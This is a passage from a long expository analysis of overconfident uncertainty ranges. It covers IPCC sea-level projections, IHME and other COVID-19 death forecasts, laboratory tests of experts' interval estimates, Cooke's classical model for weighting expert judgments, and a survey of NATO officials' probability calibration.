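Since the 2007 report was written, the ice sheets have lost ice much faster than before. In an IPCC table reproduced by GreenFacts, Greenland and Antarctica each added about 0.21 millimetres a year to sea level between 1993 and 2003, with an uncertainty of ±0.35 for Antarctica. *Improved closure of the global mean sea level budget* puts the average rise from 1993 to 2023 at 3.4 millimetres a year and attributes 17% of it to Greenland and 13% to Antarctica, or about one millimetre a year together. If both sets of figures are right, the ice sheets added some 1.3 millimetres a year after 2003, about three times the earlier rate. Antarctica lost ice, although the IPCC had expected in 2001 that it would gain ice as the climate warmed.

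Later IPCC reports included more of the ice-sheet contribution in the main range.

| IPCC report | Projected rise by about 2100 | What the range claims | Rapid ice flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.09–0.88 m | no stated probability | no allowance for instability in West Antarctica |
| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 m | central 90% of model results, likelihood not assessed | recent speed-up continues at a constant rate |
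| 2013 | 0.28–0.98 m | at least 66% for each scenario | included, apart from a collapse of parts of Antarctica |
| 2021 | 0.28–1.01 m | at least 66% for each scenario | only processes modelled with at least medium confidence |

The figures are not strictly comparable, since they cover different periods and emission scenarios. The stated probability also changed in 2013, when the IPCC began to treat the central 90% of sea-level model results as having only a 66% or greater chance of containing the actual rise. Even so, the top of the 2021 range is 0.42 metres above the top of the 2007 range. The illustrative addition for faster ice discharge would have closed less than half of that gap.

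The 2021 range is still incomplete. Turner (2023), in *Illustrative Multi-Centennial Projections of Global Mean Sea-Level Rise*, explains that the IPCC could not project the total rise from all plausible processes because the uncertainty was too deep. The Antarctic Environments Portal notes that Antarctica has contributed less to past sea-level rise than Greenland or mountain glaciers but is the main source of uncertainty about future rise. A good match between past projections and past sea level is therefore only limited evidence that the top of the range is high enough.

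### A close total from offsetting errors

The IPCC's 1996 report appeared soon after satellites began measuring sea level, so researchers can now compare its projections with 30 years of independent measurements. Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues did so in 2025. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the most likely projection was a rise of almost eight centimetres, and the oceans rose by nine. But the report underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than two centimetres.

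If the IPCC's total was about one centimetre too low and its ice-sheet contribution was at least two centimetres too low, it must have overestimated the other contributions combined by at least about one centimetre.

The close total is a success for people who needed to know how far the sea would rise by the 2020s, but it tests a best guess, not the width of a range. It also provides less evidence about 2100 than it seems to, because offsetting errors may grow at different rates. Suppose the one-centimetre overestimate grows in proportion to time, while the two-centimetre underestimate grows with the square of time because ice-sheet loss is accelerating. After 100 years the errors would be about three and 22 centimetres, so the projection would be about 19 centimetres too low. If both errors grew in proportion to time, it would be only about three centimetres too low. Researchers can distinguish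 between these cases by measuring each contribution separately, but not from the first 30 years of the total alone.

The reviewers of WASH-1400 also faced errors in opposite directions, but they had no measurements of the parts and could not tell which error was larger. Sea-level researchers can correct the ice-sheet estimate directly. If they correct only that estimate, the total may become less accurate for a while, because the overestimates that used to offset the ice-sheet error will remain.

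### Experts' estimates of ice-sheet loss

Because the models omitted or disagreed about rapid ice flow, some researchers asked glaciologists for ranges instead. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, interviewed 22 specialists and gave more weight to those who did well on calibration questions. With two degrees of warming, the combined median for the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 was 26 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 81. With five degrees, the median was 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178. Including seawater expansion and mountain glaciers, the chance of a total rise above two metres in the five-degree case was more than 5%. The highest figure in the IPCC's 2007 report, including the illustrative addition, had been 0.76 metres.

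The experts also estimated how strongly rapid ice losses in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would tend to occur together. Allowing for this tendency widened the combined range and raised its upper end. Analysts make the same kind of correction for common cause failures in reactors.

Most of the added uncertainty is above the median. In the five-degree case, the 95% level is 127 centimetres above it. A level equally far below the median would require the ice sheets to grow enough to lower the sea by 76 centimetres, which glaciologists do not expect. A widening factor that stretched both sides of a range equally would therefore put too much of the extra width below the median.

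Nobody can check these ranges against the outcome before 2100. Their width partly reflects disagreement among the experts, who had seen the same rapid changes in the glaciers and the same new models of collapsing ice. The IPCC still used them in 2021, alongside ice-sheet models, in a separate projection that included processes in which it had low confidence. For the highest emissions, *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* puts that projection's 83rd percentile at 1.61 metres, 0.60 metres above the top of the main range. Grinsted and Christensen had noted in *The transient sensitivity of sea level rise* (2020) that a number of experts thought a rise beyond the IPCC's range substantially more likely than its assessments implied.

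## Prediction intervals for COVID-19 deaths

Unlike sea-level ranges for 2100, the ranges that forecasters published for COVID-19 deaths could be checked against a count the next day. From March 2020, forecasters published them for every American state several times a month, so analysts can directly measure how often the counts fell inside the ranges. The misses are not independent, however, because one wave of infections can affect many states at once.

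### How the first IHME model produced its intervals

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington made the best-known early forecasts, which came up at White House press conferences. Many epidemic models simulate how infection passes between people. IHME's first model, released on 26 March 2020, instead fitted a curve to the deaths recorded so far. According to IHME's technical appendix, *CurveFit Tool and Analyses* (2020), the curve for cumulative deaths per head was

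*D*(*t*) = (*p*/2) × [1 + erf(α(*t* − β))]

where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve related to the normal distribution. The level *p* sets the final death rate, α sets how fast deaths rise, and β is the day on which daily deaths peak. Daily deaths then follow a symmetrical bell curve, proportional to exp(−α²(*t* − β)²).

A bell curve is hard to fit early in an epidemic. On such a curve, the daily growth rate falls by the same amount every day, and deaths peak when it reaches zero. If deaths are growing at a rate of 25% a day and that rate falls by 1.25 percentage points each day, the peak is 20 days away, with 12 times as many daily deaths as today. If the rate falls by one point each day instead, the peak is 25 days away, with 23 times as many daily deaths as today, and the final death toll is more than twice as high. A few days of noisy counts are not enough to distinguish between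 these cases.

IHME therefore used data from Wuhan to estimate the time from distancing measures to the peak in daily deaths. Manchester Ink Link's *IHME COVID-19 model updated with improving forecasts, including for NH* reprints the institute's explanation that Wuhan was the only place where daily deaths had peaked by 26 March. By 5 April, seven regions of Italy and Spain also seemed to have peaked, and they had done so sooner after distancing than Wuhan. The modellers could not have estimated how much this delay varies using only one epidemic.

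For its first intervals, IHME used standard approximations to estimate the uncertainty in its model's parameters from the data and the variation between places. It then drew many sets of parameters, computed a curve from each, and took its 95% interval from the spread of the curves. The interval therefore included uncertainty about the parameters but not about the shape of the curve. Every curve in the family falls as fast as it rose and ends near zero, so no choice of parameters produces a long plateau or a second wave. Similarly, no input to Japan's hazard maps could produce a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku.

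The draws also represented the average curve, not the count on a particular day. If IHME had known that a state's expected daily deaths were exactly 25, an interval for the curve would have had no width, but the actual count would still have varied by chance between about 16 and 35 on 95% of days.

### Next-day forecasts for the states

In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) compared IHME's intervals with the deaths that Johns Hopkins University recorded in each state. The table gives their results for one-day-ahead forecasts. If the intervals had been calibrated, recorded deaths would have fallen outside them in about 5% of states.

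| Date | Outside the 95% interval | Deaths below it | Deaths above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 73% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | 67% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | 76% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | 51% | 29% | 22% |
| 4 April | 26% | 24% | 2% |
| 8 April | 18% | 14% | 4% |
| 13 April | 16% | 14% | 2% |
| 17 April | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 28 April | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| 29 April | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 May | 55% | 47% | 8% |

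The direction of the misses reversed between Monday 30 March and Tuesday 31 March, which suggests that delays in weekend reporting caused some of them. For 1 April, coverage fell as the forecasts used more recent data. The interval issued three days ahead contained the count in 43% of states, the one issued two days ahead in 37%, and the one issued the day before in 24%. This would happen if each new day of data narrowed the interval more than it improved the forecast.

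In early April IHME changed how it calculated its intervals. It hid part of each location's data from the model, measured how far the resulting forecasts missed, and based the new intervals on those errors. More of the actual death counts then fell within the intervals, but Marchant and colleagues found no improvement in the best guesses. The intervals had become much wider relative to the forecast deaths, and the reviewers doubted that ranges that wide would help hospital planners much. This is a fair criticism of the forecasts but hardly of the correction, since narrower intervals around the same best guesses would have been wrong more often.

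IHME's major revision in early May narrowed the intervals again, and coverage fell to 45% for 2 May. Part of this decline arose because the institute had begun to smooth the death counts before fitting them, with a procedure that could use reports from up to ten days either side, so its intervals described the trend rather than the reported number. The intervals issued at the same time for Monday 4 May contained the reported count in only 23% of states, and in 71% the count fell below the interval. For Tuesday, coverage was 55%, and the misses were split almost evenly between counts above and below the interval. Marchant and colleagues argued, however, that an interval for a smoothed trend understates the risk to a hospital, which has to treat the patients who actually arrive.

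### Forecasts of the total death toll

Next-day coverage is also a poor guide to longer forecasts. On 17 April, every state's death count fell inside its next-day interval. That same day, UT Austin's *New model forecasts 9 states likely to see peak in COVID-19 deaths* (2020) compared IHME's forecasts for 1 May with those of a new model that included more sources of uncertainty. For Wisconsin, IHME forecast at most five deaths on 1 May, while the new model allowed for up to 89.

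IHME's national totals, most of which ran to 4 August, changed repeatedly.

| Release in 2020 | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | 93,531 | 39,966–177,866 |
| 5 April | 81,766 | 49,431–136,401 |
| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063–140,381 |
| 29 April | 72,433 | 59,343–114,228 |
| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092–242,890 |

The new way of calculating uncertainty did not widen every range. Between 2 and 5 April, the range for deaths on the peak day widened from 1,216–4,136 to 1,282–7,703, while the range for total deaths narrowed.

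The 29 April range, which International Business Times reported, was the last from the curve-fitting model. GeekWire's *Coronavirus modelers raise projected U.S. death toll* put the Johns Hopkins count at 62,951 a day later. IHME's best guess therefore implied about 9,500 more deaths in three months, fewer than four days' worth at the mid-April peak of 2,481 a day (IHME, 2020). The Los Angeles Times' *My research team makes COVID-19 death projections* (2020) reported more than 133,000 deaths by 10 July, so the total had passed the top of the range more than three weeks before the forecast period ended. The 4 May range did far better, since the toll would have had to rise by another 110,000 in the remaining 25 days to exceed it.

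IHME had assumed that distancing measures would stay in place, and in its 4 May release it attributed the higher figure to rising mobility and the expected easing of restrictions in 31 states. These changes explain some of the error, but during the five days in which the best guess rose by 86%, IHME also replaced the model with one that simulated transmission and could produce a resurgence. IHME had already acknowledged in the appendix that many real peaks were wider or less symmetrical than the original curve. Relaxed distancing also cannot explain the next-day misses in March, because people who die of COVID-19 have usually caught it weeks earlier.

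### Scenarios that assume no response

On 16 March 2020, *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), from Imperial College London, estimated that an unmitigated epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The estimates assumed no control measures or spontaneous change in behaviour, a scenario the researchers called "unlikely". They published the figures to show what a response might prevent. Both countries did respond, so the United Kingdom's official count of about 75,000 deaths in 2020 cannot show that 510,000 was too high.

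The same report's figures for other policies depended on R₀, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune, and on the number of intensive-care cases that triggered the measures.

| Policy in Great Britain | Deaths in two years, R₀ from 2.0 to 2.6 |
|---|---|
| No response | 410,000–550,000 |
| Case isolation, household quarantine and general distancing | 44,000–120,000 |
| The same measures with schools and universities closed | 5,600–48,000 |

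The choice of policy changed the result far more than R₀ did. Quoting only the first row as a forecast leaves out the largest source of uncertainty about what would happen. The ranges also understate the researchers' uncertainty, because the table holds the death rate among infected people fixed at 0.9%, which the researchers estimated with a 95% range of 0.4% to 1.4%. Scaling the no-response figure of 510,000 in proportion gives a range of about 230,000 to 790,000. *Estimates relative impact different COVID-19 control measures UK*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, gave a range of 250,000 to 470,000 for an unmitigated epidemic.

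Researchers can still test a scenario's inputs. By October 2020 the Imperial team estimated that 1.18% of infected people in the UK had died, within the team's March range. Testing the whole scenario requires another model. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) reports an estimate that 3.2 million people in 11 European countries would have died by 4 May without measures such as lockdowns. The estimate gives the March figures only limited support, since researchers at the same university produced it and nobody observed the epidemic without a response.

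On 24 June, IHME forecast 179,106 American deaths by 1 October, with a range of 159,497 to 213,715. If at least 95% of people wore masks in public, it forecast 146,047, with a range of 140,849 to 153,438. The ranges do not overlap, so a planner who took either one as covering every likely outcome would have ignored the uncertainty about mask use.

### Ranges from experts and the public

Survey respondents also gave ranges that were too narrow, even though they did not have to assume a particular curve or policy. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople, nearly all between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and one virologist. For each of four questions, participants gave a best guess and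 then a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. The table shows the share of ranges that contained it.

| Question | Experts | Most numerate quarter of laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by the end of 2020 | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| UK infections by the end of 2020 | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | 42% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 57% | 27% | 20% |

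Across the four questions, 44% of the experts' ranges contained the outcome, compared with 12% of laypeople's. Numeracy made little difference, since the figure was only 16% for the most numerate quarter of laypeople. The experts' advantage was probably greatest on the last two questions, because many of them would have seen early estimates of the fatality rate.

Bias was part of the problem. The experts' median guess for UK deaths was 30,000, about 40% of the official count of 75,346. But they overestimated the worldwide fatality rate, with a median of 10 deaths per 1,000 infections against a later estimate of 4.55, so raising all their answers would have made that one worse.

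The 402 expert ranges provide much less evidence than 402 independent tests would, because they all concern one pandemic and some of the answers are linked. Recchia and colleagues calculated the number of UK infections by dividing deaths by the estimated fatality rate, which was the answer to another question. Only the number of deaths was a direct count. Asking for a best guess first also tends to make people's ranges narrower. The experts were recruited through social media and answered without preparation, so their results may not apply to government advisers who spend weeks on a forecast.

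Infectious disease modellers did badly over short periods too. Recchia and colleagues describe a survey of 18 American modellers on 16 and 17 March 2020. The modellers' combined 80% range for reported cases on 29 March was 10,500 to 81,500, but the count was 139,061. Their 80% range for American deaths in 2020 contained the outcome of about 380,000, but it extended to 1.2 million.

### What combining models improved

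The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up with a university laboratory in April 2020, collected forecasts from dozens of teams and combined them each week. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models, including the combined one, on their forecasts of weekly deaths in the 50 states one to four weeks ahead. The forecasts covered 79 weeks, ending in October 2021. Hub organisers had asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but most teams assumed a particular course of events.

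For all 28 models, the 95% ranges contained the actual number of deaths less than 95% of the time. Among the 27 models other than the combination, the median was 78%, a miss rate more than four times the stated 5%. The table compares the combination with some of the other models. Its last column gives an error score, relative to a simple baseline, that counts both the width of the ranges and the size of the misses.

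| Model | Coverage of 95% ranges | Coverage of 50% ranges | Error relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| Baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| IHME's later model | 59% | 25% | 0.79 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% | 1.37 |

The baseline repeated the latest week's deaths and took its range from earlier week-to-week changes. Only three models, one of them the combination, had better coverage. Basing ranges on recent errors therefore made them nearly adequate without any theory of how the disease spreads, but the baseline's best guess was less accurate. IHME's later model, by contrast, had ranges that were much too narrow but an overall error 21% lower than the baseline's.

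Combining models helps because some of their errors cancel. Suppose ten models each give 95% ranges that contain the outcome 78% of the time, and half the variance of their errors is common to all of them. If the combined range is as wide as the average one, it will contain the outcome 90% of the time. Adding more similar models could raise this to at most 92%, because the common errors don't cancel.

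The combined forecast's 50% ranges were slightly too wide and its 95% ranges too narrow, so large errors were more common than its forecasts implied. Widening all its ranges by the same factor would have improved the 95% ranges but made the 50% ranges worse.

### Longer forecasts and turning points

Most models' coverage changed little between one and four weeks ahead. Errors were about 76% larger at four weeks, but the teams widened their ranges roughly enough to compensate. For the few teams that forecast up to 20 weeks ahead, coverage was stable or declined further ahead, and the largest increase in error came from underestimating deaths. Cramer and colleagues conclude that these models did not allow enough for new surges. Deaths are one of the easier quantities to forecast, because they follow reported infections by some weeks.

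In selected waves, the models generally predicted too few deaths while the toll was rising and too many while it was falling. When they all erred in the same direction, combining them could not remove the error. During the late-2020 wave in North Dakota and the summer 2021 wave in Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell within the combined forecast's 95% intervals. In waves in Louisiana and Michigan, coverage reached 95% or more, but only because the intervals were very wide. *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data* found that the reliability of one-week-ahead forecasts of cumulative deaths also changed over time. The combined forecast's intervals did especially well in May and June 2020, but most models had trouble producing reliable intervals between August and December.

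Results for selected waves make the forecasts look worse than they were on average, because analysts can identify turning points only afterwards. Cramer and colleagues caution that scoring models only on the weeks around turning points could favour a model that regularly predicts extreme changes, including in the many weeks when none occurs.

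## Controlled tests of ranges given by experts

The COVID-19 forecasts all concerned one pandemic, so many of their misses had a common cause. Psychologists reduce this problem by asking people for ranges on dozens of different questions with known answers. In such tests, 90% ranges typically contain the true value 30% to 60% of the time. Most participants have been students answering questions they knew little about, such as how long an Asian elephant is pregnant, so these results do not show how experts would do in their own fields.

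### Experts and novices on the same questions

In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals for 90% ranges on the same 40 questions. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. The researchers told participants to expect about four of the true answers to fall outside their ranges.

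| Type of question | Experts' coverage | Novices' coverage | Experts' ranges compared with novices' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 44% | 41% | centred closer to the truth, and narrower |
| Quantities | 43% | 36% | centred closer to the truth, about as wide |

Coverage depends on how wide a range is relative to the assessor's typical error. An expert whose errors and ranges both shrink by half has the same coverage as before. This is roughly what happened on the percentage questions, where the difference in coverage between experts and students was not statistically significant. Experts did slightly better on the questions about quantities, probably because many of the IT figures ran into billions and the students did not make their ranges wide enough. If the experts' errors followed a normal curve, ranges with 44% coverage would have to be about 2.8 times as wide to reach 90%.

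People who consult experts may overestimate how often the experts' ranges contain the true value. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students expected coverage of 75% from experts and 48% from novices, which was nearly right for the novices but far too high for the experts.

Earlier tests of professionals had similar results. Advertising, petroleum and money management staff gave 90% and 95% ranges that typically contained the answer 40% to 60% of the time. In a test of exchange rate forecasts one day and one week ahead, experts' best guesses were more accurate than novices', but both groups' ranges contained the actual rate between 40% and 56% of the time.

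Geotechnical engineers did worse on a problem from their own work. In *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions* (1976), Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven of them how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each engineer gave a best guess and a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the ranges contained it. If the engineers were calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of seven misses would be one in 128, though they may have shared some errors because they were all judging the same clay.

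### How the classical model scores experts

Roger Cooke and colleagues at Delft University of Technology developed the "classical model" in the 1980s to score experts on calibration questions and then combine their answers. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) gives the formulas. An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for a quantity divide its possible values into four intervals, which should contain the true value with probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05.

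The analyst then counts the share *sᵢ* of true values that fell in each interval across *N* calibration questions, and calculates

*r* = 2*N* Σ*ᵢ* *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

The accuracy score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get an *r* at least this large. Analysts approximate it using the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table applies the formula to four imaginary experts who each answered ten questions.

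| True values in the four intervals | Coverage of 90% ranges | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 5, 0 | 90% | 0.68 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 2, 3, 2, 3 | 50% | 0.014 |
| 0, 1, 9, 0 | 100% | 0.024 |

The last expert had no misses but still scored badly, because nine of the ten true values were above the best guess. The score therefore penalises bias as well as overprecision. A short test is also easy to pass. Analysts conventionally reject an expert's calibration if the score is below 0.05, and the second expert passes with a coverage of only 60%. The approximation is rough with only ten questions.

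An information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with a background range, which the analyst makes slightly wider than the span of all the experts' answers. If every value in the background range is equally likely, the score for one question is

*I* = Σ*ᵢ* *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*bᵢ*)

where *bᵢ* is the share of the background range that lies in the expert's interval *i*. With a background range from 0 to 100, percentiles of 20, 40 and 60 give a score of 0.56. Halving the width, to 30, 40 and 50, raises the score to 1.15.

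The analyst multiplies the accuracy score by the average information score to get each expert's weight, and sets the weight to zero if accuracy is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score. With this rule, an expert who answers many questions gets the highest expected weight by stating honest beliefs. The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights. A common variant recalculates the weights for each question, so that experts count for less on questions where they give unusually wide ranges.

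In the study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, the nine experts' accuracy scores ranged from about two in a billion to 0.45. The expert who gave the narrowest ranges on the questions the study was meant to answer had the lowest accuracy score, and the expert who gave the widest had the highest. The performance-weighted combination gave weight to only two experts. According to Colson and Cooke, it scored 0.93 for accuracy, while an equal-weight combination of all nine scored 0.044. The 0.93 overstates the method's accuracy because the analysts used the same 13 questions to choose the weights and to test them.

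### Scores from professional panels

By 2006, analysts had applied the classical model to 45 panels on subjects such as nuclear accidents, volcanoes and banking. The panels produced over 67,000 probability distributions. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analysed roughly 5,000 of the 90% ranges from this collection, all on questions for which the true values had become known. The degree of overconfidence differed significantly between studies, between experts in the same study and between questions. Much of the difference between questions may have been chance, since some questions had several outcomes and these varied a good deal.

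Colson and Cooke compared the accuracy scores of 320 experts from 33 studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015. If all 320 had been calibrated, about 16 would have scored below 0.05 by chance, but 233 did. About a third scored below 0.0001. These were established specialists answering questions about their own fields, usually in person and after some instruction in probability, so bored students and obscure questions do not fully explain the laboratory results.

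*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three quarters of the experts still failed the accuracy test at the 5% level. Their stated percentiles were unreliable, but the accuracy score also counts bias, so some of them may have failed for that reason rather than because their ranges were too narrow.

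About four fifths of the 33 studies had at least one expert who did well, with a score above 0.05, and about two thirds had two or more. But whole panels sometimes did badly. In a study of how radioactive material moves through soil, all four experts scored poorly on 31 calibration questions, and neither way of weighting their answers helped. Cooke and Goossens attribute this to the small panel and bad luck. Bad luck does not convincingly explain an accuracy score of 0.0001, although shared mistakes can make such a score less improbable than the formula implies.

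### Whether the differences between experts persist

Performance weights only make sense if some experts are reliably better than others. An expert may have scored well because the questions happened to suit them, or badly because they were tired. To test whether such chance effects could explain the differences in scores, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned each panel's ranges to imaginary experts, question by question, then scored the imaginary experts in the same way as the real ones. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies.

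If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average accuracy score should have been in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in two or three studies, but it was in 20. The researchers estimate that luck alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels, so in most panels some experts really were better at stating their uncertainty.

This test shows that skill persists from one calibration question to another, but it does not show that weighting experts by their scores gives better ranges. To test the weighting, Cooke and colleagues set the weights with 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested the combination on the rest. The performance-weighted combination had a higher overall score than the equal-weight one in 42 of the 49 studies, but its advantage came from narrower ranges. Its average accuracy score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights,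 and a perfectly calibrated assessor would average 0.5. An analyst worried mainly about overprecision therefore has little reason to prefer performance weights to equal ones, though the tests were weak because each used only a few questions.

The weights can also be unstable. For the glaciologists' estimates of ice-sheet loss, the researchers tried all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the 16 calibration questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one version. For seven of those eight, the weight varied from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions the researchers left out.

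### Averaging distributions and averaging end points

An analyst can easily make overprecision worse when combining several experts' ranges. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends produces a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and lies entirely outside both. The averaged range hides the experts' disagreement, which is the analyst's best evidence that the answer is uncertain.

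Averaging the distributions preserves the experts' disagreement. The analyst gives each distribution half the weight, so the 5th percentile of the combined distribution is the first expert's 10th percentile. If each expert's probability is spread evenly between the stated percentiles and the medians are 0.5 and 10.5, the combined 90% range runs from about 0.06 to 10.94. This range includes a wide gap where neither expert expects the answer to be, but it contains the true value if either expert is roughly right.

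Some statisticians recommend averaging the end points because averaging distributions can produce ranges that are too wide. This is a drawback when the experts are well calibrated and disagree only by chance, but such cases appear to be uncommon in the panel data. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that combinations made by averaging percentiles scored below 0.05 for accuracy in 18 of 33 studies, and below 0.001 in nine. Equal-weight averages of the distributions never scored below 0.04 in the same studies.

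Averaging experts' distributions also gives more accurate best guesses than averaging their medians. In a study for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across 570 calibration questions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times as large as the error from using the median of an equal-weight combined distribution, and 1.65 times as large as the error from using the median of a performance-weighted one.

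Adding more experts does not reliably improve accuracy. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels, each with at least ten experts and ten calibration questions. The experts' percentage errors had a heavy tail, and as more of the 10,189 forecasts were included, very large errors kept appearing and the average error never settled. Averaging a panel's medians was only slightly better than picking one of its experts at random.

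Agreement among experts did not indicate accuracy either. Experts whose ranges contained or missed the true value on the same questions as their colleagues' ranges tended to be the most accurate members of accurate panels but the least accurate members of inaccurate ones. Without calibration questions, an analyst cannot tell which kind of panel has agreed.

### Probabilities given by national security officials

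In the largest recent test, participants gave probabilities that statements were true instead of giving ranges. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. A typical statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements given a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those given a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even judgments of 0% or 100% were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

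Friedman scored each official by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them would have done better by always answering 50%. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they had useful knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled its value. About 96% would have improved their scores by making every answer less certain.

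These answers were quick intuitions on a survey, and officials may take more care over real decisions. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident. The size of any gap also depends on how researchers choose the questions, which is disputed. The survey is therefore better evidence of how people judge uncertainty without feedback than of how often official assessments are wrong.

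### Training and question format

Before the survey, Friedman told a random subset of the officials that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. He also showed them a graph of the earlier results. Officials spent an average of two minutes on this material. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. The improvement closed about two fifths of the gap between the untrained officials and someone who always answers 50%, and greater caution accounted for 91% of it. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

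More thorough training may reduce overconfidence more. In a 1982 study that McKenzie and colleagues describe, professional auditors estimated account balances after detailed instruction in probability, and could revise their answers after further review. Their 98% ranges contained the true value 93% of the time, which is far better than usual, and their 50% and 80% ranges were somewhat too wide. The study had no untrained group, so the auditors' familiarity with the task may explain part of the result. Weather forecasters, who get frequent feedback, are the usual example of a profession that has learned to state its uncertainty well.

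The wording of the question also affects calibration. Soll and Klayman found in 2004 that people gave better calibrated ranges when they answered separate questions about the lower and upper ends than when they stated the whole range at once. An analyst can also ask people, after they have given a set of 90% ranges, how many of the ranges they think contain the true value. Their answers usually fall between 90% and the percentage that actually do, and one study found this for experts as well as novices. These estimates are still too optimistic, but they give the analyst a reason to widen the ranges before any true values are known.

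The national security officials were no less overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. Their forecasts were even more overconfident than their judgments about present facts, although the forecasting questions may have been harder.

In another variation, half the officials estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100% at most. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110% on average, which suggests that people too readily believe whichever statement they read. Friedman recommends asking about several possible explanations or outcomes together, so that assigning a high probability to one leaves less for the others.

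Interviews may work better than questionnaires. Almost all of the 33 studies Colson and Cooke reviewed took place in person, and experts did worse in a large World Health Organization study conducted remotely. The panels differed in other ways, so the remote format may not be the cause.

### From calibration questions to unprecedented events

Researchers have rarely been able to check a panel's answers to its target questions, the ones it was set up to answer. According to Colson and Cooke, analysts later obtained the true values in only two of the 45 studies up to 2006, and in none of the 33 that followed. Researchers therefore test weighting by setting the weights with some calibration questions and checking the results on others.

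Experts' scores on calibration questions are a better guide to their performance on the target questions when the two sets are similar. In a study for a Dutch property investor, the calibration questions were about office rents in large cities, and the target questions were about rents at the investor's own buildings, which the analysts could check a year later. An expert who misjudged the first would probably misjudge the second. General knowledge questions are much less useful, because experts do no better on them than other people and their scores do not predict how well they will do in their own fields.

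Cooke and Goossens argue that a problem is suitable for expert judgment only if relevant theories and measurements exist, even though nobody can measure the quantity itself. Their example is the toxicity of a chemical in humans, for which there are tests on other species. If analysts cannot find relevant calibration questions, Cooke and Goossens advise them not to seek a validated combination of expert judgments, but to survey the range of expert opinion or give equal weight to different interest groups.

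An unprecedented event may have no close equivalent of those animal tests. Calibration questions can still show whether an expert tends to give ranges that are too narrow, and most experts in the Delft collection had reason to distrust their own percentiles. But an expert can learn to give well calibrated ranges for rents or fish catches, where the causes are familiar and last year's figures are a guide, and still have the wrong model of an event that has never happened. So a poor score is a good reason to doubt an expert's range for such an event, but a good score is much weaker evidence that the range is wide enough.

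## Repeated physical measurements and rules for widening ranges

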